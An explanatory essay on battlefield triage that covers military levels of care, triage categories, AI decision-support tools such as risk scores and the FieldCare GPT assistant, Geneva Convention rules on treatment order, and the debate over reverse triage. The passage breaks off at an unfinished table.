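# Medical neutrality, human oversight and liability in algorithmic battlefield triage

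## What is battlefield triage, and what do algorithms do in it?

Battlefield triage means deciding the order in which to treat or evacuate wounded people when they cannot all be helped at once. Medics and doctors do it, and so, very often, do soldiers with only first-aid training. They work mostly by sight and touch, looking for heavy bleeding, checking that the casualty can breathe and feeling for a pulse at the wrist. Armed forces, universities and companies are now building software for this work. Some programs estimate who is likely to die, others advise a soldier on what to do next, and engineers are working on machines that would give some treatment themselves. Triage is as much a legal matter as a medical one, because treaties limit the grounds on which a medic may prioritize one wounded person over another.

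### From the point of injury to the hospital

A wounded soldier passes through a series of levels of care, which NATO armies call roles. *A Beginner's Guide to Army Healthcare System*, a summary from the US military's medical research funding office (CDMRP), places the start of Role 1 at the point of injury, where care may come from the casualty, a comrade, a "combat lifesaver" (a non-medical team member with extra first-aid training) or the medic. Role 1 also includes the aid station close behind the fighting. Role 2 adds fuller resuscitation and, in many units, emergency surgery. Role 3 is a hospital in the theatre of war, and Role 4 is a hospital at home or in another safe country. The U.S. Army's field manual *Army Health System* (2020) covers these roles in the same chapter as eligibility for care, meaning whom a military facility will admit.

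A different person makes the decisions at almost every step. Under CoTCCC's *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026), which a US military committee writes for care before hospital, responders who are under fire first return fire and take cover, and the main treatment they attempt is to stop life-threatening external bleeding. Casualties are ranked after the unit has secured the area. The responder then reports to the tactical leader and to a Patient Evacuation Coordination Cell, which arranges transport. The evacuation crew is told, at a minimum, whether each casualty is stable, what the injuries are and what treatment the casualty has had, and then examines everyone again.

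The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) also lets that crew's medical provider overrule the medic on the ground about loading, because the position of the resuscitation equipment in the aircraft matters. On a large helicopter, the crew loads "priority" stretcher cases before "urgent" ones so that the urgent casualties come off first at the hospital. An observer who assumed that the casualties in greatest medical need were loaded first would therefore be wrong.

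Triage becomes a ranking of patients when resources are scarce. For *Enhancing Mass Casualty Response in the US Department of Defense*, researchers asked 46 people from across the department to agree on a definition of a mass-casualty event. Their definition centers on a change of aim when resources run short, from doing the most for each patient to doing the greatest good overall. In real events, the numbers of casualties and medics make this change hard to avoid. Rush, Lauria and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Triage in Military Mass Casualty Response*, collected accounts of 29 military events between 1996 and 2022, with 1,075 casualties. The median event had fifteen casualties and three medics.

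Drones have also made time scarcer. *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026), presented at a US military medical conference, reports that drones watch and strike evacuation routes, so the wounded often can't reach hospital within the "golden hour" that Western armies used to meet. On Ukraine's Dobropillia front in autumn 2026, a wounded soldier had to be given over a litre of blood where he lay before a ground robot could take him the 14 km out of danger, according to *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026). Whoever is beside such a casualty has to make decisions that a hospital team would once have made.

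### How responders sort the wounded

US Army doctrine has long used four categories:

- **Immediate:** the casualty will die without prompt treatment and has a good chance with it.
- **Delayed:** the casualty needs surgery or other serious treatment, but can wait for it.
- **Minimal:** the injuries are light, and self-aid or a comrade's help will do for now.
- **Expectant:** the casualty will probably die even with the best treatment that the carers can spare.

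Medics under pressure seem to drop the scheme. None of the 29 events that Rush and colleagues studied involved a formal triage algorithm, meaning a named procedure that checks set physiological signs in a set order. In 28 of them, the medics sorted the living into two groups, under labels such as "urgent" and "non-urgent", though many of these medics had never met or trained together. The evidence comes from combat, but it relies on the recollections of special-operations medics whom the researchers reached through professional networks, and 21 of the events took place in Afghanistan. Civilian responders behave similarly. In a 2018 survey that Rush and colleagues cite, ambulance clinicians reported formal triage in 68.7% of training exercises and 16.3% of actual mass-casualty incidents.

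*Triage in Action* (Remley, Shackelford and colleagues, 2025), a wider review that led to a change of doctrine, combined case reviews, field surveys and existing doctrine. It found that responders had not used colour-coded tags and five-category algorithms in 93% of the mass-casualty cases examined, and that no triage algorithm had proved effective in a real mass-casualty event in combat. It recommended that an experienced medic or clinician lead the sorting by judgment.

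The committee adopted their method in 2025, and its May 2026 guidelines still refer responders to it. CoTCCC's *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines* describes two passes. On the first, responders give immediate lifesaving care, such as applying a tourniquet or opening an airway, and separate the urgent (people who are dying now) from everyone else. On the second, slower pass, they use three categories. *Urgent* casualties will survive only with immediate surgery, rapid resuscitation or other advanced treatment. *Priority* casualties have serious injuries that need surgery or advanced treatment later. *Routine* casualties include people with minimal injuries and also expectant casualties, for whom responders will keep lifesaving treatment to a minimum.

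The three words match the existing evacuation categories, so a platoon leader who hears "urgent" over the radio knows what transport to ask for. The drawback is that "routine" now covers both people who will live without much help and people whom the medics expect to die. (The explanatory part of the same supplement lists expectant casualties as a separate, fourth group.) If software gave only "routine" as its output, the user would have to find out which group was meant.

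In the second pass, a program cannot assign a casualty's category from data on the patient's body alone, because the category also depends on the blood supply, the aircraft and the other casualties. Remley and colleagues describe a casualty who is bleeding inside the torso, where no tourniquet can reach, and who may live only if a transfusion starts within 36 minutes and a surgical team takes over within 60. That casualty is urgent if blood and a surgeon are within reach, but otherwise is routine and expected to die.

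### What the software does

Four types of system are in view, and they differ in what they take in and in who acts on the result.

| Type | Input | Output | Who acts | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure | An estimate of the risk of death or the need for massive transfusion | Medic or doctor | Researchers have tested scores on past combat casualties; Ukraine reports AI triage modules in use |
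| Image and drone assessment | Photographs, ultrasound, video, terrain data | A casualty's location or a suspected injury | Medic or rescue team | Ukraine reports AI in use to locate the wounded; ranking from a distance is experimental |
| Language-model assistants | A typed question or a photograph | Treatment advice in words | A soldier without a medic, or a medic | In development; one has had trials on training courses |
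| Devices that treat | Sensors on or in the body | A physical act, such as pressure on a wound | The machine | Experimental or at the concept stage for bleeding control |

The first three types are advisory systems, which make recommendations and leave any action to a person. Some devices in the last row are closed-loop systems, which measure a patient and adjust the treatment without a human command for each change.

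Risk scores have the largest body of combat data behind them. *Salvage the Survivable*, an August 2026 conference presentation by Byrne, Piehl and Rayburn, cites a 2024 analysis of 12,268 combat casualties in which triage tools that use vital signs predicted death within 24 hours and massive transfusion with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91. For deaths, the AUROC is the probability that a tool gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen casualty who died than to one who lived. Chance would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. The results are good, but they come from past casualties and cannot show that a medic using the score would have saved more people.

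When a casualty has no pulse, none of the tools can distinguish a heart that is still beating weakly from one that has stopped. This matters because blood given to a patient whose heart has stopped is no longer available for someone else. Byrne and colleagues propose adding a portable ultrasound scan to the second pass, which would take under 30 seconds and be read by the medic without an algorithm. They report 87.9% sensitivity and 90.4% specificity for paramedics in New Orleans. This evidence is civilian, and two of the three presenters disclosed ties to medical-device companies, one of them an ultrasound manufacturer.

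It is less clear how far such tools have reached the front. In an article from the American College of Surgeons, a Dr. Kolesnikov said that Ukraine's military medical system relies on AI modules built into separate devices, including modules for triage, and has no central program that gathers all the patient data and makes recommendations. NextGen Defense, a trade outlet, reported that the US Air Force's casualty-care software, BATDOK, has AI-enabled monitoring, and quoted a vice-president of the contractor BAE Systems praising it. Neither article reports a measured effect on patients.

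Drone and image analysis is better developed for finding casualties than for ranking them. Kolesnikov said that AI helps Ukrainian troops locate their wounded and assess the terrain, and that ground vehicles with autonomous navigation can fetch casualties where the risk to medics is too high. It is harder to judge from the air how badly someone is hurt, and projects such as the British triage drone ATRACT are still at the research stage. In *The Future of Combat Medicine* (Quinn, Elenberg and Elster, 2026), the physician John Quinn, a medical volunteer in Ukraine, writes that AI decision support will play a major role, but he counts sensor-driven mass-casualty triage as part of "the next leap".

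### ALICE and FieldCare GPT

Language-model assistants have drawn the most recent attention. Johns Hopkins APL (2023), a US research laboratory, built a prototype called CPG-AI for battlefield medical advice, and *Building a tactical medical chatbot for conflict and low-resource settings* (Hassan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another for frontline responders. In September 2026, news reports presented two more, ALICE and FieldCare GPT, as help for soldiers who have no medic with them. One report, BriefTea's *New AI tools help troops treat battlefield wounds alone*, is a three-sentence digest of a Business Insider article and does not independently confirm it.

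Little public information is available about ALICE. According to BriefTea's summary, the app uses Google's Gemini model to identify injuries from photographs and suggest treatment protocols, and it is still in development. The summary includes no accuracy figures. Photographs are also a limited input for this purpose because they cannot show the bleeding inside the torso that Remley and colleagues had in mind.

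Tran, a co-inventor of FieldCare GPT, described it in slides presented a month before the news reports. A University of Pittsburgh team adapted it from an existing chatbot and gave it 29 military medical texts. It runs on a high-performance laptop with no internet connection, which matters because an enemy can locate radios and phones by their signals. In a pilot, six experts judged its answers to fourteen questions on injuries such as burns, crush injury and penetrating trauma. On average they found 95.2% acceptable, which corresponds to about four rejections in 84 judgments. They objected to the wording of two answers and the order of the program's recommendations. A larger study with 200 prompts has begun.

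The team also ran the program alongside two law-enforcement first-aid courses in California, one of them for police-dog handlers, and recorded no inappropriate answers. All of this evidence comes from expert review and training, not from combat or patient outcomes, and the injuries on the question list do not test whether the program can rank several casualties against one another. Speed would also be an obstacle to ranking casualties. The average reply took 48 seconds, so one reply for each of fifteen casualties, the median in the events that Rush and colleagues collected, would take twelve minutes on one laptop, not counting the time to type the questions. The delay matters much less when caring for one casualty over many hours of waiting, which is the use the program's makers describe.

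Machines that treat the wounded are the least mature of the four types. NextGen Defense describes MASH, a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as an autonomous robot that would move through the body, find the source of bleeding and stop it. The ground robots already used in Ukraine carry casualties but do not treat them.

### Fairness, oversight and responsibility

All four types raise a problem of fairness between sides. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order of treatment, whichever side the casualty fought on. Developers could break that rule unintentionally, for instance if they built a risk score from their own soldiers' records and its estimates were less accurate for enemy fighters and local civilians. They also cannot simply copy a good medic's decisions, because medics disagree about hard cases. DARPA and the British defence laboratory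 Dstl have studied such decisions under a programme called In the Moment.

Human oversight takes skill and time. A person can reject or change an advisory system's recommendation only after noticing that something is wrong. FieldCare GPT and ALICE are for soldiers without a medic, who are the least able to notice. A trained medic could notice, but one with five casualties may not have the minute it takes to check.

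Users asked the makers of FieldCare GPT for a "90% solution", which means accepting some wrong answers. That is reasonable when the alternative is no medical advice at all. But if a casualty dies after a wrong answer, the soldier who followed it, the commander who issued the laptop, the manufacturer, the state and the regulator that allowed the product to be used have all contributed, and it is not obvious which of them should be held responsible.

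## What does the law of war require when wounded people are put in order?

The law on the order of care rests on one sentence in Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on soldiers wounded on land: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The same article prohibits adverse distinction, which means treating a wounded person worse because of sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or anything similar. From 1864 until 1949, the treaties prohibited only distinctions based on nationality. States lengthened the list because of what they saw in the Second World War.

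### Whom the rule binds, and from when

Two Protocols that states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977 extend the rule to wounded civilians and to civil wars. Their texts appear in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC has also collected the customary rules, which bind states through their settled practice whether or not they have joined a treaty. Rule 110 of that collection, as given in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Wounded and Sick Persons*, is nearly word for word the rule in the Protocols.

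| Text | Conflicts covered | Whose wounded | What may decide the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Convention, Article 12 | Wars between states | Members of armed forces and some people who accompany them | Urgent medical reasons |
| Article 3, common to all four Conventions | Civil wars | Everyone out of the fight | No rule on order, but a ban on adverse distinction |
| Protocol I, Articles 8 and 10 | Wars between states, and some wars of liberation | Soldiers and civilians | Medical grounds |
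| Protocol II, Article 7 | Civil wars in which an organised armed group holds territory | Everyone, whether or not they fought | Medical grounds |
| Customary Rule 110 | Both kinds of war | Everyone | Medical grounds |

Common Article 3 is the weakest of these texts. Its list of forbidden grounds, which the ICRC reprints in its commentary *Conflicts Not of an International Character* (2016), leaves out political opinion, an obvious ground for mistreatment in a civil war. Political opinion has to fall under the list's closing words, "any other similar criteria".

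The United States has ratified neither Protocol, so for American forces the rule rests on the Conventions and custom. American doctrine is still strict. The U.S. Air Force's *Law of War* (2019), an appendix to its medical doctrine, lists examples of Geneva Conventions violations. The first is making treatment decisions on any basis other than medical priority, urgency or the severity of wounds. It also commits U.S. forces to following the law of war even when they fight groups that ignore it.

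These duties begin when the conflict does. Under Article 3 of Protocol I, they last until the general close of military operations or the end of an occupation, and longer for people still awaiting release. An army that buys triage software in peacetime must therefore meet these duties when using it from the start of the fighting. Any soldier who comes upon a wounded enemy, not just a member of the medical corps, must give him whatever care he can, even if the soldier's only medical help is an app.

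A person is legally "wounded" if they need medical care and refrain from any act of hostility. Article 8 sets no minimum severity. A man with a shattered leg who keeps firing is not yet protected. Once he stops, he is protected, and his priority for treatment depends on his injury. A triage program would therefore misapply the hostility condition if it lowered a casualty's score because he had been shooting ten minutes earlier.

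Article 10 of Protocol I requires care "to the fullest extent practicable and with the least possible delay". What is practicable depends on a force's resources, so a unit with one bag of blood doesn't break the law by transfusing only one person. Mačák (2020), an ICRC legal adviser, explains in the post *If I can’t feed you, do I have to let you go?* that the law requires at least first aid and basic care, and beyond that the best a force can do with its capacities and in the prevailing security situation. He quotes the ICRC's updated commentary on Article 12, under which the medical staff of a well-resourced party must do more than the staff of a poor one.

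The excuse, however, applies to the amount of care and not to the grounds for distributing it. In Article 10, the word "practicable" qualifies the duty to provide care, but the ban on non-medical distinctions is in a separate sentence without that qualification. Mačák draws a similar line for prisoners of war, arguing that states can obey prohibitions without spending resources because they only have to abstain. Ranking the wounded by their injuries instead of their uniforms likewise requires no extra medical supplies.

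### Which factors are medical

None of the treaties lists the factors that count as medical, so the answers below are interpretations of the texts, and some are more certain than others.

**Severity** counts, and the Air Force doctrine names it, but it is a poor stand-in for urgency. Suppose that three casualties have the following chances of survival (the numbers are invented):

| Casualty | Treated now | Treated in an hour | Lost by waiting |
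|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| B | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| C | 3% | 0% | 3 points |

Ranking by severity would put C first, while ranking by chance of survival would put A first. But an hour's delay would harm B most, and harm from delay is the most natural meaning of "urgent medical reasons". A score that predicts death, like those researchers have tested on past combat casualties, would put C first. Such a score uses medical data but does not measure urgency, which Article 12 makes decisive.

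**Chance of survival** counts too. Giving a dying person lower priority when treatment can't help is consistent with Article 12, even though a literal reading might seem to put that person first. Delay does them no medical harm, though this reasoning doesn't cover pain relief. According to the Centre for Military Ethics, a British teaching centre, carers go by clinical severity in a major incident but by ability to benefit from simple interventions in a mass-casualty event. The Protocols' phrase "medical grounds" accommodates both criteria more easily than Article 12 does.

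**Resources needed** is the hardest to judge of the factors that might be lawful. The centre quotes a set of ethical principles for health care in armed conflict that allows distinctions based on "clinical need and available resources". If one casualty needs six units of blood and three others need two each, choosing the three means comparing medical benefit among patients who are all present, and most readers would call that medical. A sound program would count only the resources the wound requires, because other needs can depend on which side a casualty is on. A wounded prisoner may need a guard, who takes a seat on the helicopter, and an interpreter at the hospital. Software that minimised seats per life saved would push prisoners down the list because of their side, without ever recording which side they were on.

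Age is not on the lists of forbidden grounds, but the lists are open-ended. A child's normal pulse differs from an adult's and old people tolerate blood loss badly, so age belongs in any estimate of risk. But giving a 20-year-old priority because he has more years left to live is a judgment about the worth of lives, which does not seem to be an urgent medical reason.

The remaining factors are easier to rule out. **Rank** falls under "other status" in Article 9 of Protocol I. Article 10 explicitly excludes **side** by protecting the wounded "to whichever Party they belong". Two provisions exclude **blame**. The preamble of Protocol I rules out distinctions based on the origin of the war or the causes for which its parties fight. Article 7 of Protocol II, as quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, covers the wounded "whether or not they have taken part", so a wounded man who laid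 a mine is ranked by the same criteria as the people who stepped on it.

**Value to the mission** is not a medical ground either, although some people defend reverse triage, which means treating lightly wounded soldiers first so that they can return to the fight. The case is less clear when a surgeon has a minor wound and could save four people once it is dressed. Treating the surgeon first has a medical purpose, but the reason lies outside the surgeon's own condition. Article 10 refers to the care that each person's condition requires, which counts against giving the surgeon priority. A lawyer could answer that the four patients' conditions require a surgeon. The texts do not settle the point, and a developer should leave it to the people on the spot instead of coding an answer.

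Commentators also disagree about what is owed to people at the back of the queue. The Centre for Military Ethics infers from Article 12 that armed forces need not treat non-urgent civilian cases, and it connects this with medical rules of eligibility, the orders on which outsiders a military hospital may admit. The inference seems hasty, because Article 12 sets who is treated first, and under Protocol I and Rule 110 a wounded civilian whose case can wait is still owed care as far as practicable. Civilians ranked last may never be treated if casualties keep arriving, but a program that ranks them last is still different from one that deletes them from the list.

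### When two casualties are equally urgent

A lone medic has two casualties, a comrade and an enemy, who are bleeding at the same rate and have the same prospects. In a version of this problem on a discussion card, the Centre for Military Ethics asks who gets a single resource when two casualties have the same triage score.

When two casualties have equal medical need, a medic may not choose between them by which side they are on, according to the plain wording of Article 10 and Rule 110. Both prohibit distinctions on non-medical grounds "among" the wounded, and neither contains an exception for ties. The best argument for treating a comrade first is that somebody must wait and no one with a greater need loses anything. This argument has some force, but the casualty who waits bears a real risk because of his side.

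When two casualties appear to have equal medical need, the first step is to look for a finer medical difference, such as which of them will deteriorate sooner. Treating the nearer casualty first is defensible because it shortens the total delay. Drawing lots fits awkwardly with a very literal reading of the rule, since chance is not a medical ground either. But the rule seems intended to prevent choices based on non-medical facts about the casualties, and a lottery uses no facts about them.

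Ties are common in practice. Medics who sort people into "urgent" and everyone else, as they did in almost all the events that Rush and colleagues collected, will often have several casualties in the urgent group. Numerical scores hide these ties. If one casualty scores 0.412 and another 0.409, and the tool's error is ten times that gap, the difference is noise. Every sorting program also has some default for equal scores. If the default is the order of registration, and a force's own soldiers are already in the database while prisoners have to be typed in, the force's own soldiers will come first in every tie. Such a preference in software is a standing policy that a lawyer can read in the code, whereas one medic's choice between two dying people leaves little trace.

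### What carers receive in return

Protocol I also protects the people who follow this rule. Article 16 forbids punishing anyone for medical work that accords with medical ethics, whoever benefits from it. It also forbids compelling carers to act against those ethics or to refrain from what they require. Under Article 15, an occupying power may not make civilian medical staff give priority to anyone except on medical grounds, so it could not lawfully oblige a local hospital to follow triage software that favoured the occupier's troops. A medic who refuses an order to accept a ranking that puts prisoners last has the same kind of legal protection.

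When a person did all the sorting, an unlawful order had to pass through someone who was entitled to refuse it. If a force automates the ranking and the medic sees only the result, the order can be carried out by changing a setting in the software. Article 16 then protects nobody, because the medic does not know there is anything to refuse.

Article 16 also protects carers from being forced to disclose information about their patients that they believe would harm the patients or their families, except where their own side's law requires it. A triage app that uploads the names, photographs and locations of wounded enemies to a shared military network could disclose the same information without the medic's consent.

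Medical units are protected from attack until someone uses them, outside their humanitarian function, to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" and a warning from the other side goes unheeded. Light weapons for self-defence and armed sentries do not count as harmful acts. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the term covers more than direct participation in fighting when applied to units and vehicles, but some lawyers argue that individual medics should lose protection only for direct participation. Mull's (2017) *A Critique of the ICRC's Updated Commentary to the First Geneva Convention* contests the ICRC's view that medics who carry anything heavier than light individual weapons lose protected status.

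### A triage drone that also watches the enemy

Suppose a medical company flies a drone over a battlefield to find casualties and estimate who is worst hurt. The drone's video also shows trenches and vehicles, and the company adds it to the commander's surveillance picture.

Article 28 of Protocol I prohibits medical aircraft from collecting or transmitting intelligence data and from carrying equipment intended for that purpose, but it allows equipment solely for navigation, communication or identification. Sharing the video feed would break this rule. Assessing the terrain for a rescue, as Ukrainian forces reportedly do with AI, is part of the medical task, but marking a machine-gun position for the artillery is not. To comply, a force could send only the casualties' positions and conditions to the rescue team and keep the raw video off the general network.

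Even without the shared feed, the drone's status is doubtful. Protocol I defines a medical aircraft as one assigned exclusively to transporting the wounded, medical staff, equipment or supplies, and a small drone that only observes people transports very little. The drone fits better as equipment of a medical unit, because the definition of such units includes searching for the wounded and diagnosing them. A triage drone would be most useful over enemy-held ground and over the contact zone, where opposing forces meet. If it counts as a medical aircraft, another paragraph of Article 28 prohibits it from searching for the wounded in those areas without the enemy's prior agreement.

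Under these rules, a force may still use an ordinary surveillance drone to look for its wounded, but the drone has no protection and the force may not put a red cross on it. The more serious risk is to the people on the ground. If the video passes through an aid station's computers on its way to the artillery, the enemy can argue that the station is being used for harmful acts. The Air Force doctrine warns that ambulance drivers who are ordered to carry ammunition forward become ordinary prisoners of war on capture, losing the special status that lets captured medics go on treating patients and go home earlier. The same reasoning would probably apply to a medic who runs a targeting feed. The warning requirement may not help much either, since a soldier under a drone has seconds to act and no obvious way to warn its operator.

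### The ranking, the medic and the state

Article 12 governs the order in which people are treated, so a biased ranking leads to a breach only when someone treats or evacuates people in that order. For the Air Force, violations of the law of war are punishable under American military law, and its doctrine makes no exception for a decision that began as a computer's advice. What the medic knew will matter to any punishment, but the casualty loses his place whether or not the medic knew the ranking was biased.

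The duties in the Conventions fall first on the parties to the conflict, which are states and, in civil wars, organised armed groups as well. Since a medic acts for the state, the state is responsible if the medic treats the wounded in an unlawful order, even if the medic could not have detected the fault. Mačák, discussing underfed prisoners, explains that conduct that falls short of a treaty duty is an internationally wrongful act, which the state must stop if it is continuing. For triage software, this means that a force that learns its program ranks enemy wounded too low must correct or withdraw it without waiting for the next scheduled update.

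Article 11 of Protocol I also prohibits a state from conducting medical or scientific experiments on people it has captured, even with their consent. The state must give them the same standard of care as its own free citizens would receive in similar medical circumstances. Letting an unproven program sort prisoners while doctors sort the state's own wounded would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

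It would be sensible for states to check all this before the software reaches the field, but the best-known duty to do so probably does not apply. Article 36 of Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful to use. It is among the rules on fighting, not those on the wounded, and a program that ranks patients is not a means of harming an enemy. Article 36 is more likely to cover the drone with the shared feed, because its video helps to find targets. For purely medical software, the duty to check comes from the general duty to respect the Conventions "in all circumstances", which is just as binding but prescribes no procedure. A defence ministry could therefore buy a triage program without the legal review it might give a rifle sight.

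## May military need ever come before medical need?

Under Article 12, a surgeon may put one casualty ahead of another only for urgent medical reasons. But an army surgeon also serves a commander who needs soldiers back in combat, a conflict that military ethicists call dual loyalty. The two duties usually agree, because an army wants its wounded to live. They conflict when surgery or drugs are so scarce that reverse triage, which treats the lightly wounded first, would return more soldiers to combat but leave badly wounded people to die when prompt care would have saved them.

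American military writers have returned to this question because they expect a war against an equal enemy, in which American forces could not count on controlling the air. Wissemann (2023), in *Large-Scale Combat Operations Will Bring New Medical Ethics Challenges*, calls the "golden hour" dead in such a war. Hurst (2024) expects evacuation and resupply to be slow, and thinks this may force medics to reverse the usual order of treatment.

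### The argument from victory

Beldowicz and colleagues proposed putting military need first in a large war in "Situational Triage", a 2022 article in the US Army journal *Military Review*. According to Butler's summary in *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2026), the soldiers who can return to duty quickest would be treated before "immediate" casualties. The reasoning is that winning as fast as possible heals the greatest number of people. Butler also invokes the "rule of salvage", which gives scarce care first to those it can make fit to fight again.

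An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a similar logic in economic terms. Medical support competes with a force's other needs, so a planner would spend on it only what adds most to combat power. Presley, in a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, argues that preparations for a war in the Indo-Pacific should include reverse triage.

The retired US Army doctor Thomas Beam, in *Medical Ethics on the Battlefield*, describes the situation in which the argument is most persuasive. A unit is losing and short of soldiers. If the lightly wounded do not go back to the fight, the enemy may overrun the position, which would cause many more casualties, including among the patients in the aid station.

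Suppose, for illustration, that treating three lightly wounded soldiers first deprives a badly wounded comrade of a 60% chance of survival, and that the enemy would kill 30 people if it took the position. Returning the three soldiers to the fight then makes up for the expected loss if it raises the chance of holding the position by two percentage points (2% of 30 is 0.6 of a life). Because the required gain is so small, serious people find the argument for putting military need first attractive. But no commander could estimate such a small difference in the middle of a battle. The loss to the comrade is fairly certain, whereas the gain is a guess by someone with a strong interest in having the soldiers back. The calculation also leaves out enemy deaths.

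Butler also likens the practice to tactical combat casualty care on a larger scale, since responders under fire shoot back before they treat anyone. The comparison is weak because returning fire protects the casualty as well as everyone else and doesn't involve choosing between patients, whereas reverse triage leaves one particular patient to die.

### Why the badly wounded come first

Hurst calls reverse triage "potentially incongruent" with humanitarian law, which seems too cautious. Beam notes that prisoners and wounded civilians would lose their priority, in violation of Article 12. The practice would breach the article even if neither group were present, because the article protects a force's own wounded as well as the enemy's. Soldiers also could not agree to the practice when they enlist, because Article 7 of the same Convention bars the wounded from renouncing their rights under it.

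Butler answers that the international rules are a "bundle of contradictions" and allow mission-centred thinking in places. The rules do leave commanders free to decide how many surgeons to deploy and where to put the hospital, but they do not allow military need to determine the order of treatment.

Butler concedes that reverse triage conflicts with the core of a medical professional's identity. Most physicians' oaths, as Beam notes when discussing forced treatment, rule out using patients as a means to someone else's ends, and a doctor who leaves a dying man to dress a cut hand has valued both patients by what they can do for the army. That is a better reason to object than "do no harm", the usual starting point in medical ethics, because when care is scarce, somebody goes without it under any rule.

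Sidel and Levy, whom Butler also discusses, conclude that physicians should not serve in uniform at all. Butler replies that no neutral body could match military doctors' training and integration with the troops, or the trust that commanders place in them. This is a good reason to have military doctors, but it does not bear on whether they should reverse the order of treatment.

The third argument is that reverse triage could damage soldiers' trust and so undermine the military effectiveness its defenders want to protect. Beam cites the view that good medical care is a "force multiplier", because soldiers take risks more readily if they expect treatment. If an army regularly treated the lightly wounded first, its soldiers would come to expect abandonment if they were severely wounded. Beam thinks this could become a "force divider", since soldiers might fight less willingly and a badly hurt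 man might see the less injured soldier beside him as the only obstacle to his own survival. Nobody has measured this effect. The damage would presumably be greater under a published policy than after a single emergency, because soldiers can plan around a policy.

### Gross on comrades and enemies

In *Caring for Compatriots*, the ethicist Michael Gross rejects the World Medical Association's position that medical ethics is the same in war as in peace. He argues that medical necessity serves each patient, while military necessity serves a people's collective life, including its security, territory and liberty. He thinks collective life will often take precedence because individual lives depend on it. He therefore calls the logic of reverse triage "morally sound" when resources are scarce, since defeat would be the worst outcome. His reasoning also puts enemy wounded last. He limits the claim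 to belligerents with a just cause, so an oppressive regime could not use it.

Gross then defends something different, which is preferring one's comrades. He describes a case from Iraq in which an American soldier and an allied Iraqi soldier both have gunshot wounds to the chest. There is one chest-tube tray and enough local anaesthetic for one patient. Participants in an American workshop chose the American, "because he's our brother". Saving either man would presumably bring the same military benefit, so Gross turns to the ethics of care, the view that close relationships create special duties, as between parent and child. He applies it to three kinds of case:

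- **Equal injuries:** comradeship may break the tie, after every impartial criterion has failed to.
- **Grossly unequal injuries:** the medic may stabilise a slightly wounded comrade, but must then attend to the dying enemy.
- **Moderately unequal injuries:** the medic may sometimes save one comrade instead of two or more strangers, or even a comrade's limb instead of a stranger's life.

He also sets limits. Strangers are still owed a minimum of care, and medical staff who have begun treating an enemy should not abandon him when their own wounded arrive.

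Gross acknowledges that departing from medical need is on its face a violation of the Conventions. His comparison with parents is the weakest part of his case because a medic, unlike a parent, controls the only chest tube on behalf of a state that has promised to distribute care by need. The just-cause condition would restrain few armies, because nearly all believe they meet it.

His two arguments also conflict. If loyalty to comrades comes first, a medic should stay with a dying friend, but under reverse triage the medic should leave that friend to treat someone who can fight tomorrow. An army that justified such loyalty on the grounds of unit cohesion could hardly expect that cohesion to survive reverse triage.

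### What armies have done

Gross writes that all military medical organisations recognise that they may have to treat those who can return to duty first. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* goes further and says the rules of mass-casualty triage oblige carers to do so. American doctrine does not support that claim, because it does not include this practice, known as reverse triage. Beam compares two editions of a US Army medical planning manual. The 1985 edition, written for a war against the Soviet Union, focused medical support on returning as many soldiers to duty as possible. The 1994 edition ranked saving lives third of six priorities and early return to duty last.

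A search of four databases, military doctrine and printed books found eighteen English-language works that discuss military reverse triage. Together they document only three possible instances: the German army's practice in the Second World War, the use of penicillin in the same war, and a reported case in the Falklands. Beam describes treating the less severely injured first as the German army's accepted model.

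Writers also disagree about the original purpose of triage. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* presents it as a method for preserving manpower, with the health of the wounded as a secondary aim. Beam points to Napoleon's surgeon Larrey, who consistently treated the most seriously wounded first, regardless of rank.

Defenders of putting military need first most readily cite the case of penicillin, and Howie (1979), in *Gonorrhoea a question of tactics*, gives a first-hand account of the British decision. In May 1943 the Allies were in North Africa, preparing to invade Sicily. Several soldiers due to lead the assault had gonorrhoea that resisted the sulphonamide drugs then in use, and they were spending their time on ineffective treatment instead of training. Penicillin would almost certainly cure them quickly, but the British Army had very little of it, and researchers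 wanted it all for research on treating wounds.

Howard Florey, who had led the work on penicillin, and the surgeon Hugh Cairns went to the War Office to object. They argued that doctors already knew penicillin cured gonorrhoea, so using it for that would teach them nothing, but did not yet know how best to use it on burns, head wounds or gas gangrene. They also warned of a scandal, with Members of Parliament asking why "scallywags" had received a drug that gallant wounded men could not get.

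Major-General Leo Poole, who controlled the allocation, referred the question to Downing Street. The file came back in about a week with a marginal note in green ink, the colour War Office staff associated with Churchill. It said that the drug must not be wasted and "must be used to the best military advantage." Howie and his colleagues debated what this meant. Poole remarked that he was the one who had "to carry the can", and ruled that the assault troops should have the penicillin. In 1966 Florey told Howie that Poole had been right.

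Howie wrote from memory 36 years later, and nobody has traced the file. Gross instead dates the decision to 1942, and Beam presents it as an American episode. *Mobilization and the AMEDD* (2023), in the US Army medical history newsletter The AMEDD Historian, reports that the American army's scarce supplies in mid-1943 went first to trials on infected wounds. This makes the American version doubtful as a general account of policy.

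The case is also a poor precedent for a medic with two patients. Poole was allocating a drug between a military use and a research programme, and in Howie's account nobody identified a wounded man who would die for lack of it. The law was also different, because states added the sentence about urgent medical reasons only in 1949. As far as Howie knew, the public did not get to judge the decision at the time. *Triage and Equality (1992)*, a historical study, fits this pattern. It found that armies and hospitals have practised utilitarian triage only sporadically, and that it typically collapses under public scrutiny.

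### Three hours of surgery

Suppose a surgical team has three hours before it must move. Five casualties are waiting, and the team can treat only one at a time.

| Casualty | Surgery needed | Survival if treated now | If treated after one hour | If treated after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
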